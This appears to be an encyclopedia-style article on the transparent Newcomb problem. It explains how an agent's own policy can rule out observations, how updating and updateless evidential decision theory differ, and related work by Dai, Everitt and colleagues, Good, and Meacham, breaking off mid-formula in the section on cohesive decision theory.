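# Transparent Newcomb and observations ruled out by the agent's own policy

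## The problem with two visible boxes, and how a policy can rule out an observation

The transparent Newcomb problem is a variant of Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. In the original, box A visibly holds $1,000, and a closed box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only B ("one-box") or both boxes ("two-box"). A very reliable predictor has already put the million into B if and only if it predicted that the agent would one-box.

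People disagree about the original problem because two simple arguments conflict. One-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. Yet B's contents are already fixed when the agent chooses, so taking A as well adds $1,000 whatever B contains.

In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The predictor fills B if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box on seeing B full. We call this the standard rule. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million in B will therefore very rarely see it there.

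Suppose that the predictor never errs, and that an agent decides in advance to take only B if it finds B full. Then B will be full, so the agent's policy has ruled out seeing B empty. The agent can still ask, before looking, what it should think and do if B is empty. The answer depends on probabilities conditional on an event with probability zero, which the ordinary rules of probability leave undefined. Philosophers disagree about whether the lack of an answer discredits the reasoning that led to the policy.

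### Where the problem comes from

William Newcomb stated the original problem in 1960, according to *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. The version with visible contents has two usual sources. One is Gibbard and Harper (1978), *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a founding paper of causal decision theory. In the passage, which Greene (2018) quotes in *Success-First Decision Theories*, the subject first takes the contents of the opaque box and learns what they are, and only then decides whether to take the thousand dollars as well. The other source is Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit with the problem. They note that it has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle about paying a rescuer after the rescue.

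Gibbard and Harper changed when the agent learns what B holds. Drescher specified that the predictor must forecast what the agent would do if it saw the million, whether or not it ever does. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) accordingly cites Gibbard and Harper for the visible boxes and Drescher for that kind of forecast.

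The term "transparency" can mislead readers of the older literature. Greene warns that John Broome, David Gauthier and Derek Parfit all use it to mean that others can predict the agent, not that the agent can see into the boxes.

### Policies, and two ways of reasoning from evidence

A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation. The agent here has two possible observations (B full, B empty) and two acts, so there are four policies. Each has a two-letter name, where O means one-boxing and T means two-boxing. The first letter is the act on seeing B full, and the second is the act on seeing B empty. For example, an agent with policy OT takes only B if B is full and takes both boxes if B is empty. Each letter is an entry of the policy, the act it assigns to one observation. An agent who tosses a coin also has a policy in this sense if the result counts as part of what it observes.

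The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it looks at the boxes, including probabilities about its own policy. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Throughout, a dollar counts as one unit of value. A conditional expected utility is the same average computed with probabilities conditional on some supposition.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the option with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it, which is the option that would be the best news. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis described this expected utility as "defined in entirely non-causal terms". Lewis preferred causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the act with the best effects while holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. It recommends two-boxing whether or not box B is transparent.

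With a closed box, EDT recommends one-boxing, since learning that one has taken only B is excellent evidence that B is full. Once the agent can see into B, the recommendation depends on what the agent does with the sight. Updating EDT first conditions on everything observed and then compares acts. For each act it computes

E[U | act, observation],

where U is utility, E stands for expectation, and whatever follows the bar is the supposition. Updateless EDT compares whole policies, and it uses the prior from before any observation:

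E[U | policy].

If the predictor is fallible, an updating agent who sees the million compares a certain $1,000,000 with a certain $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. Its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents of B, because it already knows them. Wolfgang Schwarz (2022), in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that in a class of undergraduates, many who one-boxed in the original puzzle agreed, after some discussion, that their reasons also supported one-boxing when both boxes are visible. Their reasons were therefore not those of EDT in its usual updating form.

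Unlike updating EDT, updateless EDT evaluates policies instead of acts and does not condition on what the agent sees. MacDermott and colleagues stress that it needs both changes. An agent who made only the first would still two-box here because, conditional on a full box and with a fallible predictor, OO and OT are each worth $1,000,000, while TO and TT are each worth $1,001,000.

### What each policy pays

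The error rate is the probability that the predictor is wrong about what the agent would do on seeing B full. The table gives each policy's expected payoff under the standard rule, for an error rate of 1% and for a perfect predictor.

| Policy | On seeing B full | On seeing B empty | Payoff, 1% error rate | Payoff, perfect predictor | Sight impossible with a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
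| OO | one-box | one-box | $990,000 | $1,000,000 | B empty |
| OT | one-box | two-box | $990,010 | $1,000,000 | B empty |
| TO | two-box | one-box | $10,010 | $0 | B full |
| TT | two-box | two-box | $11,000 | $1,000 | B full |

The values in the 1% column depend on q, which is Yudkowsky and Soares's symbol for the probability that the agent two-boxes on seeing B empty. If the agent would one-box on seeing B full, the predictor gets this right 99 times in 100, fills B, and the agent collects $1,000,000. The other time, B is empty and the agent gets $1,000 with probability q. The expected payoff is $990,000 + $10q.

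If the agent would two-box on seeing B full, the predictor leaves B empty 99 times in 100, and the agent again gets $1,000 with probability q. The other time, the predictor errs and fills B, and the agent gets $1,001,000. The agent's expected winnings are therefore $10,010 + $990q. Setting q to 0 or 1 in each case gives the four figures in the table. MacDermott and colleagues derive two of them differently, by asking what an agent would gain by binding itself beforehand to one-box on seeing B full. Its expected winnings rise from $11,000 to $990,010.

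The first letter has by far the larger effect on expected payoff. Switching it from T to O adds about $980,000, whatever the second letter is. For an agent who would one-box on a full box, two-boxing on an empty one adds only $10, because that agent so seldom meets an empty box. With these stakes, OT has a higher expected payoff than TT whenever the predictor's error rate is below about 49.98%, which is barely better than a coin toss.

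At an error rate of zero, OO and OT have equal expected payoffs, because the $10 difference between them came entirely from the one case in 100 in which the predictor was wrong. An agent with either policy is certain to find B full, so an empty B is an excluded observation for that agent, meaning that it has probability zero given the agent's policy. Likewise, an agent with TO or TT is certain to find B empty, so a full B is its excluded observation.

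Every policy thus contains one entry that a perfect predictor will never let the agent use. Expected utility puts no weight on that entry, so comparing policies by expected utility does not determine how the agent should fill it in.

### Conditional probability when the condition has probability zero

The standard definition of conditional probability is a ratio. For any two propositions X and Y,

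P(X | Y) = P(X and Y) / P(Y), provided that P(Y) is greater than zero.

If an agent's prior gives each of the four policies a probability of one quarter, and the predictor has a 1% error rate, the agent finds B full with probability 0.5. It finds B full and then two-boxes with probability 0.005, since this happens only when the agent has TO or TT and the predictor errs. The probability of two-boxing given a full box is therefore 0.005/0.5, or 1%.

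Now suppose Y has probability zero. "X and Y" cannot be more probable than Y alone, so it also has probability zero, and the ratio becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Multiplying out does not help, because the formula then requires a number r such that r × 0 = 0, and every number works. The prior therefore places no constraint on the conditional probability. Conditional expected utility is calculated from conditional probabilities, so it is undefined too.

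*Two-boxing is irrational* argues that in the original, closed-box puzzle, once an agent is certain that it will two-box, its probability of getting the million conditional on one-boxing is undefined. This is easy to mistake for a very low probability. If the agent is even slightly less than certain, the conditional probability stays as high as it was before the decision.

Lewis encountered the same gap. He had argued that no predictor could adopt a policy of rewarding whichever choice EDT counts as irrational, because convincingly announcing the reward would make that choice rational by EDT's standard. Critics objected that if the agent is certain it will take both boxes, the probability of the million conditional on taking one is undefined, so the argument can't proceed. Lewis replied that an agent who is already certain what it will do is no longer deliberating.

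Yudkowsky and Soares draw a harsher conclusion, which they trace to Wolfgang Spohn's 1977 work. An evidential reasoner with a sufficiently extreme prior about its own behaviour can end up doing anything. An agent certain that it will pick up a $1 bill cannot evaluate picking up the $100 bill beside it, so it takes the $1 bill.

These older problems arise from an agent's certainty about itself. They disappear under the modest assumption that, before looking, the agent gives each of the four policies a probability above zero. E[U | policy] is then defined for all four, even with a perfect predictor, so updateless EDT can compare them. In the transparent problem, the quantities that remain undefined involve what the agent sees.

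### An impossible sight and an impossible act

With a perfect predictor and visible boxes, a probability of zero can appear in two places, which discussions of the problem often conflate.

An agent with policy OT that sees B empty has made an observation its own policy rules out. The prior did allow for an empty box B. With a quarter of the probability on each policy, the chance of finding B empty was one half, all of it from TO and TT. An agent that conditions only on B being empty therefore concludes that it has TO or TT, with equal probability. The problem arises only if it also keeps supposing that it has OT, because "I have OT and B is empty" has probability zero and nothing conditional on it has a defined value. The expected payoffs of one-boxing and two-boxing are therefore both undefined, even though the agent can see $1,000 in box A and nothing in box B.

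Now suppose an agent that has not settled on a policy sees B full. This observation had a prior probability of one half, so it raises no difficulty by itself. But a perfect predictor fills B only for agents with OO or OT, and both policies one-box on a full box. Seeing B full therefore rules out two-boxing, since the two together have probability zero. One-boxing has a value of $1,000,000, but the value of two-boxing is undefined, even though the agent seems able to take both boxes.

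A rule for handling undefined acts can settle what to do after seeing B full, but not what an agent with policy OT should do after seeing B empty. In the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares give for EDT, the agent does not consider acts with probability zero. If the predictor is perfect and B is full, updating EDT therefore one-boxes because one-boxing is the only candidate left, without comparing it with the $1,001,000 from two-boxing. (Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that their evidential agent two-boxes in the transparent problem, but they assume a 99% accurate predictor and a prior that does not already rule out two-boxing.) When an agent with policy OT sees B empty, every act is undefined, so skipping the undefined acts would leave nothing to choose from.

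Seeing B empty, unlike seeing it full, rules out no act, because the standard rule requires the predictor to be right only about what the agent does when B is full. Agents with TO one-box when B is empty, agents with TT two-box, and a perfect predictor is right about both. An updating agent who sees B empty can compare $0 with $1,000 in the usual way, provided it has not also assumed a policy that rules out what it sees.

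The two forms of EDT therefore face different difficulties. Updating EDT conditions on both the act and the observation, so it can run into an act that the observation excludes. Updateless EDT conditions on the policy alone, and no undefined quantity arises while it is choosing. Its difficulty arises afterwards, if the agent commits to OT, looks, and has to interpret an empty box.

### What a predictor can and cannot forecast

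In looser statements of the problem, the predictor fills B if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box, without the qualification "on seeing B full". Omitting this is harmless when B is closed, but when B is open, no predictor can follow the rule for every agent.

- An agent with OO one-boxes whatever it sees, so the predictor should fill B.
- An agent with TT two-boxes whatever it sees, so the predictor should leave B empty.
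- An agent with OT one-boxes if B is full and two-boxes if B is empty. Either content makes the matching prediction come true, and the instruction does not determine which to pick.
- An agent with TO does the reverse of what the content indicates. If the predictor fills B, the agent two-boxes; if the predictor leaves B empty, the agent one-boxes.

More computing power would not help the predictor forecast the last agent's choice. Showing the agent the contents of B reveals the prediction, and someone who learns what a predictor has forecast can do the opposite, as a comment on *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* points out.

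MacDermott and colleagues trace the problem to circular dependence. Under the looser instruction, the content of B depends on the act, and the act depends on the content of B because the agent looks first. They add that describing the link as mere correlation does not remove the circularity. For an agent with TO, it is false that B is full in 99% of the cases in which the agent one-boxes and empty in 99% of the cases in which it two-boxes, however the correlation is supposed to have come about. One response, which they attribute to Christopher Meacham, is to forbid agents from having such policies. They instead propose letting the prediction depend on the agent's policy, not on the resulting act.

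The standard rule does this because the question "what would this agent do on seeing B full?" has exactly one answer for each of the four policies. An agent with TO causes no paradox. The predictor correctly foresees that it would two-box on a full box and leaves B empty, so the agent takes only the empty box and gets nothing. Other repairs are possible, but they change which policies pay. For example, a strict rule fills B only for agents who one-box whatever they see, while a matching rule requires only that the content of B fit the act that follows.

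Under the standard rule, the agent's choice tests the predictor's forecast only when B is full, because the forecast is about what the agent would do on seeing a full box. If someone who would have one-boxed on a full box finds B empty and sensibly takes both boxes, the predictor has made a mistake that no onlooker can detect. People who find B empty may protest that they would have left the thousand behind if it had been full, and the only reply is to cite the predictor's record with full boxes.

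Under the standard rule a perfect predictor is coherent, but it still produces the conditions of probability zero, so a common formulation stipulates that the predictor might be wrong. For example, it has been right in a couple of dozen games but not in a thousand, or it is right 99% of the time but not 99.9%. The stated purpose is to avoid a distracting extra problem, in which an agent who sees B full and considers two-boxing has to condition on something it can see is impossible.

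Any error rate above zero is enough. Two-boxing on a full box is then worth $1,001,000, and for an agent with OT, two-boxing on an empty box is worth $1,000. These values stay the same however small the error rate is, but they are undefined when it is zero. So the stipulation makes the calculations possible by replacing the question about a perfect predictor with a similar question that has an answer. It leaves open what to say if the predictor cannot err and an agent with OT sees an empty box.

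### Three views

There are three competing views about what such an agent should do. On the first, the agent should condition on the box it sees and compare acts from there, which means two-boxing on a full box whenever the comparison is defined. On the second, the agent should choose its policy in advance and use the observation only to look up which act the policy prescribes, so it never has to condition on the observation. On the third, an observation that actually occurs was never impossible, so an agent that believes its policy is OT and sees B empty has to give up an assumption about either the predictor or its own policy.

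## First view: condition on the box you see

An agent who holds the first view sees $1,000,000 in box B and treats that as given. It can take that money alone or take the $1,000 in box A as well. Its choice won't change B's contents or give it more evidence about them, so it takes both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this conclusion but call it the most common view of the problem, and causal and evidential decision theorists can agree on it.

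The evidentialist's argument rests on the principle of total evidence, that an agent should base its probabilities on everything it knows. When B is closed and the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, an agent that one-boxes can be 99% confident of getting a million. Once the agent has seen the money, that 99% no longer reflects everything it knows. An agent that left the $1,000 behind because one-boxers usually find the million would be relying on a probability it held before it looked.

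An agent who two-boxes after seeing a full box learns that the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes. This is no reason to avoid two-boxing, because the mistake leaves the agent with $1,001,000.

An obvious objection is that agents who reason this way rarely see a full box. Evidentialists like to ask causal decision theorists why they aren't rich if they are so rational. In the transparent problem, evidentialists face the same question and have to give the causalist's answer, that the predictor penalises a sensible response and the agent can't change that once it is looking at the boxes.

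### The calculation, and what happens when the predictor is perfect

Suppose again that the agent's prior gives each of the four policies a probability of one quarter, and write ε for the error rate. Before looking, the probability that B is full and the agent one-boxes is (1 − ε)/2. The probability that B is full and the agent two-boxes is ε/2. The payoff depends only on the act and on what B holds, so

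E[U | one-box, B full] = $1,000,000 × ((1 − ε)/2) / ((1 − ε)/2) = $1,000,000

E[U | two-box, B full] = $1,001,000 × (ε/2) / (ε/2) = $1,001,000.

The error rate cancels because it affects how often an agent two-boxes in front of a full box, but not what the agent gets when it does. The prior cancels in the same way, provided it gives some probability to two-boxing on a full box. The agent also takes both boxes when B is empty, so updating EDT produces the policy TT at every positive error rate.

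When the error rate is zero, the second line becomes 0/0. Yudkowsky and Soares's rule is to ignore acts with probability zero, which leaves only one-boxing when the box is full. The agent still two-boxes when the box is empty, so its policy changes from TT to OT.

| Error rate | Probability of a full B and two-boxing | Value of two-boxing on a full B | Advice on seeing B full | Expected payoff of an agent who follows the advice |
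|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | $1,001,000 | two-box | $101,000 |
| 1% | 0.005 | $1,001,000 | two-box | $11,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.00005 | $1,001,000 | two-box | $1,100 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | one-box | $1,000,000 |

As the predictor improves, the agent gets poorer, with an expected payoff that falls towards $1,000. Then, at perfection, it gets the million.

The rule in the last row gives the profitable answer in the usual problem by luck, so the row does not show that one-boxing is better. Suppose box A held $10,000,000 instead of $1,000, and the predictor were still perfect. An agent that took both boxes whatever it saw would leave with $10,000,000. But an agent that saw B full and skipped every act with probability zero would still take only B and leave with $1,000,000.

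An evidentialist might fill the gap with a limit, giving two-boxing the $1,001,000 it is worth at every positive error rate, but this limit assumes that the agent cannot misread the box. Suppose that an empty B sometimes looks full and a full one sometimes looks empty, and that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do if B looked full. If the agent two-boxes when B looks full, either the predictor was wrong or B is really empty. These explanations are equally likely if the agent misreads B as often as the predictor errs. Two-boxing is then worth only $501,000, and updating EDT one-boxes.

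With a 1% error rate for the predictor, updating EDT two-boxes only if the agent misreads fewer than about one box in 100,000. If both error rates shrink towards zero, the advice in the limit depends on which shrinks faster. The case for two-boxing therefore requires the agent to see the million so reliably that it misreads boxes about a thousand times less often than the predictor errs.

### A model in which EDT one-boxes

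Not everyone agrees that EDT two-boxes here. Di Lavore and Román (2023) argue in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* that EDT recommends one-boxing in the transparent problem, just as it does when B is closed. They find this perhaps surprising and support it with a diagram and an appeal to "the same reasoning".

Their framework comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. A partial Markov category describes random processes that can fail. To impose a constraint, the modeller adds a step that fails when the constraint does not hold, then discards the failed runs and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. In a problem with finitely many possibilities, this is ordinary conditioning.

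In their general model of a decision, an environment produces a hidden state and an observation. The agent receives the observation and acts, and a further process checks that the act is compatible with the state and computes the utility. To evaluate an act, they average the utility over the runs in which the agent performs it. This general method has no step that keeps only the runs in which the agent sees a full box.

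An appendix contains a program for the closed-box problem, which makes it easier to see what they condition on. The program does the following:

1. It draws an act at random, with equal chances of one-boxing and two-boxing.
2. It draws a prediction in the same way, independently of the act.
3. It discards the run if the prediction and the act differ.
4. It discards the run if the act is not the one under evaluation.

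There are four equally likely combinations of act and prediction, but only one remains for each act. One-boxing leaves the combination in which the agent gets the million, and two-boxing leaves the one in which the agent gets only the small sum, so one-boxing is better.

Di Lavore and Román give no program for the transparent version. If the same reasoning means these four steps, their result is that one-boxing is better news for an agent who has not yet looked. Updating EDT gives the same result. The disagreement is about an agent who has looked. To represent that agent, the program would need a fifth step that discards every run in which B is not full.

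With that step added, one-boxing still has a surviving run, worth $1,000,000. Two-boxing has none, because a full B means the prediction was one-boxing, and step 3 has already discarded every run in which the agent's action doesn't match the prediction. This leaves nothing to rescale for two-boxing, which is the same 0/0 as in the calculation above. Di Lavore and Román note that rescaling has a unique result only where the probability of failure is less than one. If step 3 instead let 1% of the mismatched runs through, two-boxing on a full box would have a surviving run, worth $1,001,000.

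So their verdict comes from a perfect predictor and an evaluation that does not fix what the agent sees. The model is no reason to think that an evidentialist who sees the million and thinks the predictor might be wrong would leave the $1,000 behind. Step 3 also imposes the matching rule instead of the standard one, so the program would discard every run of an agent with TO, because that agent never matches the prediction it sees.

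### Choosing whether to look

So far the agent has had no choice about seeing into box B. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) let it choose. They study agents who act several times and observe something after each act, and they find two natural ways to extend EDT to such problems. The two extensions differ in how much of the agent's own future behaviour counts as evidence.

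Let h be the history so far, a the next act, e the observation that follows it, and u(e) the utility of that observation. Let π be the agent's policy, and V the value of continuing with π. *Action-evidential* theory uses only the next act as evidence:

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)],

where the sum runs over all possible observations e. *Policy-evidential* theory adds the supposition that the agent's later acts will also follow π:

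V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a, later acts follow π) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)].

Both theories also require the policy to be time-consistent, meaning that the act it prescribes after every possible history must be the best one by the same measure. This stops a policy-evidential agent from, for example, planning to do something bizarre if it rains in order to make rain less likely.

The two theories disagree in one example, where an agent may have a parasite that makes people want to pet cats. The agent can pay a doctor for a cure, or skip the doctor and perhaps meet a kitten later. A policy-evidential agent plans not to pet the kitten, takes that plan as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent treats not petting a kitten as evidence only when there is a kitten to pet, so it pays for the cure.

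In "Newcomb with looking", the agent first decides whether to look into B and then takes one box or both. Everitt and colleagues give B an even chance of being full and assume that the decision to look is not evidence about whether it is. The prediction matches the agent's final act 99% of the time, whether or not the agent looked. The table gives the value of each policy in dollars, with Everitt and colleagues' names for the policies in brackets. The last column is for causal decision theory.

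| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then OO (curious one-boxer) | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then TT (curious two-boxer) | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, then OT (fatalistic) | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, then TO (paradox-lover) | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Don't look, one-box (incurious one-boxer) | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
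| Don't look, two-box (incurious two-boxer) | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The curious one-boxer does as well as the incurious one by the policy-evidential measure. But neither kind of evidential agent can follow the curious one-boxer's policy, because after looking it would take both boxes, as any updating agent would, and so end up as a curious two-boxer. Knowing this, both kinds decline to look, and then one-box. A causal agent is indifferent to looking, since it will take both boxes anyway.

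Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility it gets, and they say the winning response by that standard is to one-box and be indifferent to looking. Their evidential agents do one-box, but only because they avoid seeing the money. Policy-evidential theory is thus still a form of updating EDT, despite its name. It uses the agent's future policy as evidence, but unlike updateless EDT, it chooses again after each observation.

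These figures don't apply directly to the standard rule, under which OT is worth $990,010 because the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing B full. In "Newcomb with looking" the predictor predicts the act the agent actually performs. OT is equally consistent with a full box and an empty one, so it is worth only $500,500. Everitt and colleagues also require every act to have a positive probability, so their error rate can never be exactly zero and their model avoids the jump.

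### What it is worth not to know

If the predictor foresees whether an evidential agent will look inside B and what it will do next, an agent who looks will two-box and can expect $11,000. An agent who doesn't look will one-box and can expect $990,000. The agent should therefore be willing to pay up to the $979,000 difference to keep B closed.

By the action-evidential measure, the limit is only $489,000, because looking and then two-boxing is worth $501,000. The $501,000 figure depends on B having an even chance of being full when the agent decides to look. An agent who knows that it will two-box after looking, and that the predictor knows this too, has no reason to expect a full box half the time, so the larger limit is the right one for that agent.

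Yudkowsky and Soares likewise point out that an EDT agent facing the transparent problem would pay for a blindfold. But the blindfold helps only if the predictor forecasts what the agent will do while wearing it. Under the standard rule, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing B full, and a blindfold does not change that forecast.

"Optional Newcomb", a case from Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), meets this condition. The experimenters will reveal what box B holds unless the agent pays them $1, and the predictor reliably foresees both whether the agent pays and what the agent finally chooses. An agent who follows EDT pays the $1 to keep the contents hidden.

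Critics consider this a defect. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is a commonplace in economics that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make it worse off. If the information might be false or misleading, the agent can ignore it. Seeing a full box is not misleading, yet an evidentialist who updates on what they see would give up almost the whole prize to avoid seeing it.

Isaacs and Levinstein are opponents of EDT, but they don't think Optional Newcomb is the most damaging case against it. The agent pays to keep B closed because its later self would otherwise choose in a way that it now regards as a mistake. It would rather commit itself to one-boxing for free, but it doesn't have that option. They contrast this with a case in which paying affects no later decision. A prisoner, John, will be tortured if a fair coin has landed tails. Twice, a light flashes red or green, and its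 colour is 90% reliable evidence of how the coin landed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later flash red as well, and his captors erase his memory between the flashes. If he pays, a red light is weaker evidence of tails, so he can be less confident that he will be tortured. EDT recommends paying, although he gets nothing else for his money. As Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge, the argument depends on a disputed assumption about how to reason when one does not know which flash one is seeing.

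### Is free information always worth having?

The evidentialist can also question the commonplace itself. It usually rests on a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, in a paper on the principle of total evidence. According to the theorem, a rational agent who can make a relevant observation for free will make it before choosing. Observing first lets the agent pick the best act for each possible result, which on average does at least as well as picking one act for all of them.

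The proof of Good's theorem assumes that each state of the world has the same probability whichever act the agent is considering. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and notes that the proof starts from Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, which makes this assumption. EDT does not make it, because it weights each state by its probability conditional on the act.

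Suppose B has an even chance of being full whatever the agent does. Then, as the table shows, the best choice without looking is to two-box, which is worth $501,000, and looking first is worth the same. Looking doesn't lower the expected payoff, as the theorem implies, so the causal agent is indifferent to it. The evidential agent values one-boxing on a closed box at $990,000, because one-boxing is evidence that B is full. If it looks first, it updates correctly but loses this benefit, because one-boxing is good news only while the agent doesn't know what is in the box.

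Ahmed and Salow (2017) argue in *Don't look now* that Good's theorem also has exceptions that don't involve predictors. In one of their examples, an unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the direction down to three neighbouring positions, with the true one in the middle. If the true position is odd, two of the three are even, and vice versa. So anyone who glances at the clock becomes two-thirds confident in the wrong answer about whether the position is odd or even. Someone who expects to be offered a bet on either answer, at 60 cents for a $1 payout if correct, would do better not to look, since looking will lead them to buy the losing bet. Their other example involves people who dislike risk in a way that standard expected utility theory does not allow.

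Neither example is much like the transparent problem, where the agent sees exactly what B holds and maximises expected utility. But they show that turning down free information is not always irrational, which is enough to answer the objection in its general form.

But Ahmed and Salow also propose a replacement for Good's theorem that is less favorable to updating EDT. They think the sound advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question whenever one can do so for free. That means choosing in advance from all the ways the act could depend on the answer, including doing the same thing whatever the answer is. Looking first is good advice only when it leads to the pattern one would have chosen in advance.

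In the transparent problem, the possible patterns are the four policies. Under the standard rule with a 1% error rate, an evidentialist choosing before it looks would pick OT, worth $990,010. If it looks and then decides, it ends up with TT, worth $11,000. So the principle that justifies refusing to look also supports settling the response to each sight beforehand, if the agent can do that for free. An updating agent can't settle its responses in advance unless something binds it to them.

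## Second view: choose the policy in advance and treat the observation as an input

People who hold the second view think that an agent can keep to a policy without being bound to it. When the agent sees that B is full, it uses the policy's entry for that observation. Seeing the money does not change the probabilities the agent uses to compare policies, so the agent has no reason to choose a policy again.

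### How to value a policy

Let π be a policy and o an observation. Updateless EDT gives π the value

E[U | π] = Σ P(o | π) × E[U | π, o],

where the sum runs over every observation that has a positive probability given π. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the policies, here OO, OT, TO and TT.
2. For each policy, it works out how probable each observation is. If the error rate is ε, B is full with probability 1 − ε for OO and OT, and with probability ε for TO and TT.
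3. For each observation that could occur, it works out the expected payoff of the act that the policy assigns to it.
4. It multiplies each payoff by the probability of the observation, adds up the results, and picks the policy with the highest total.
5. It looks at the boxes and performs the act that the policy assigns to what it sees.

For OT with a 1% error rate, the total is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, the $990,010 found earlier.

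Leaving out observations with probability zero may look like a trick for avoiding the undefined term, but it follows from what an expected value is. The basic formula multiplies each payoff u by the probability of getting it together with a particular observation:

E[U | π] = Σ u × P(u and o | π),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a payoff and an observation. As long as the prior gives π some probability, every term here has a definite value. If o has probability zero given π, then so does "u and o", and the term is zero whatever the payoff. Splitting P(u and o | π) into P(o | π) and a probability conditional on both π and o is a convenience, available only when P(o | π) is positive.

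For OT and a perfect predictor, the calculation is therefore 1 × $1,000,000. The agent doesn't need a value for E[U | OT, B empty], because setting it to $1,000 or to a loss of a billion dollars would give the same total.

### The empty box that the theory ignores

OO and OT are both worth $1,000,000, so updateless EDT permits either policy. If the box is empty, however, the agent gets $1,000 under OT and nothing under OO.

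Suppose the best policy rules out k observations, the agent has m possible acts at each, and no prediction depends on what the agent would do there. Then m^k policies tie for the highest value. With two acts and ten excluded observations, that is 1,024 policies.

Before the agent looks, it has good reason to be indifferent, because with either policy it is certain that it will never see B empty. A defender could argue from this that the tie is harmless. But if the agent looks and B is empty, its choice determines whether it gets $1,000. The theory gives that money no weight, because it evaluates the policies only once, using a prior that rules out this agent being in this position. Under updating EDT, by contrast, an agent that has not assumed a policy should take both boxes.

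A tie-breaking rule would help, for example one that lets the predictor err once in a billion games, but it would be an addition to the theory.

### Wei Dai's updateless decision theory

The word "updateless" comes from updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai (2009) proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009 and notes that it does not yet use that name.

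Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. The world is a program, or one of several possible programs, that runs S. S evaluates Y by working out what would follow if it returned Y on input X. Every part of the world that runs S on X would then get Y, as would any part that runs a different procedure logically guaranteed to give the same answer, such as a perfect predictor's model of the agent.

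S then picks the output with the highest expected utility. The probabilities come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which estimates how the programs would run given each output. Dai does not explain how to build it and lists reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

S never conditions on X. Some possible worlds never give S the input X and turn out the same whatever S would return for it, so S can ignore them without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest.

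Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. A fair coin determines what happens to an agent that has $100. On heads, someone asks it for the $100. On tails, it receives $10,000 if a predictor finds that it would have paid on heads. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that would pay ends up with nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050. An agent that would refuse has $100 either way. S therefore pays when its input is "heads", although an agent that had updated on the coin would consider only the request for $100.

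An updateless agent still responds to evidence, as Dai's second example shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls. S must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the colour that comes up. Its input is the list of colours so far. The best map from lists to answers always gives the share of red balls among those remaining, the same answer a Bayesian who updated after every draw would give. S responds differently to different lists because different balls remain in the worlds where it receives them.

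The 2009 version chooses an output only for the input that has arrived. In February 2010 Dai published a revision that chooses the whole map from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives formulas for both. In the original version, the value of output Y on input X is

EU(Y on X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where E is a possible history of all the world programs and M is the probability of that history if the algorithm were to return Y on X. In the revised version, the value of a complete map f is

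EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

The revised algorithm can do this calculation before it receives any input. It finds the best map, f*, then returns f*(X) when it receives X. Such a map is a policy, so the formula has the same form as the one for updateless EDT, with M in place of a conditional probability.

The revision matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms. One sees the number 1 and the other sees 2, and they win a prize only if they press different buttons. An agent that evaluates one output at a time has to guess what it would do on seeing the other number, and may have no basis for a guess, whereas an agent that evaluates whole maps from observations to outputs can choose "left on 1, right on 2".

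### Cohesive decision theory

A similar theory came out of a debate in academic philosophy about binding. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that disaster does not count against a decision theory if following the theory leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) rejects this defence because giving the agent a way to bind itself creates a different problem, and doing well in that problem does not excuse doing badly in the original one. The defence would work if every decision rule needed binding to avoid the disaster, but Meacham describes one that does not need it, which advises agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do.

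The rule, cohesive decision theory, compares comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem, and a decision problem consists of the agent's current degrees of belief, its current utilities, and the acts available. The value of a strategy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

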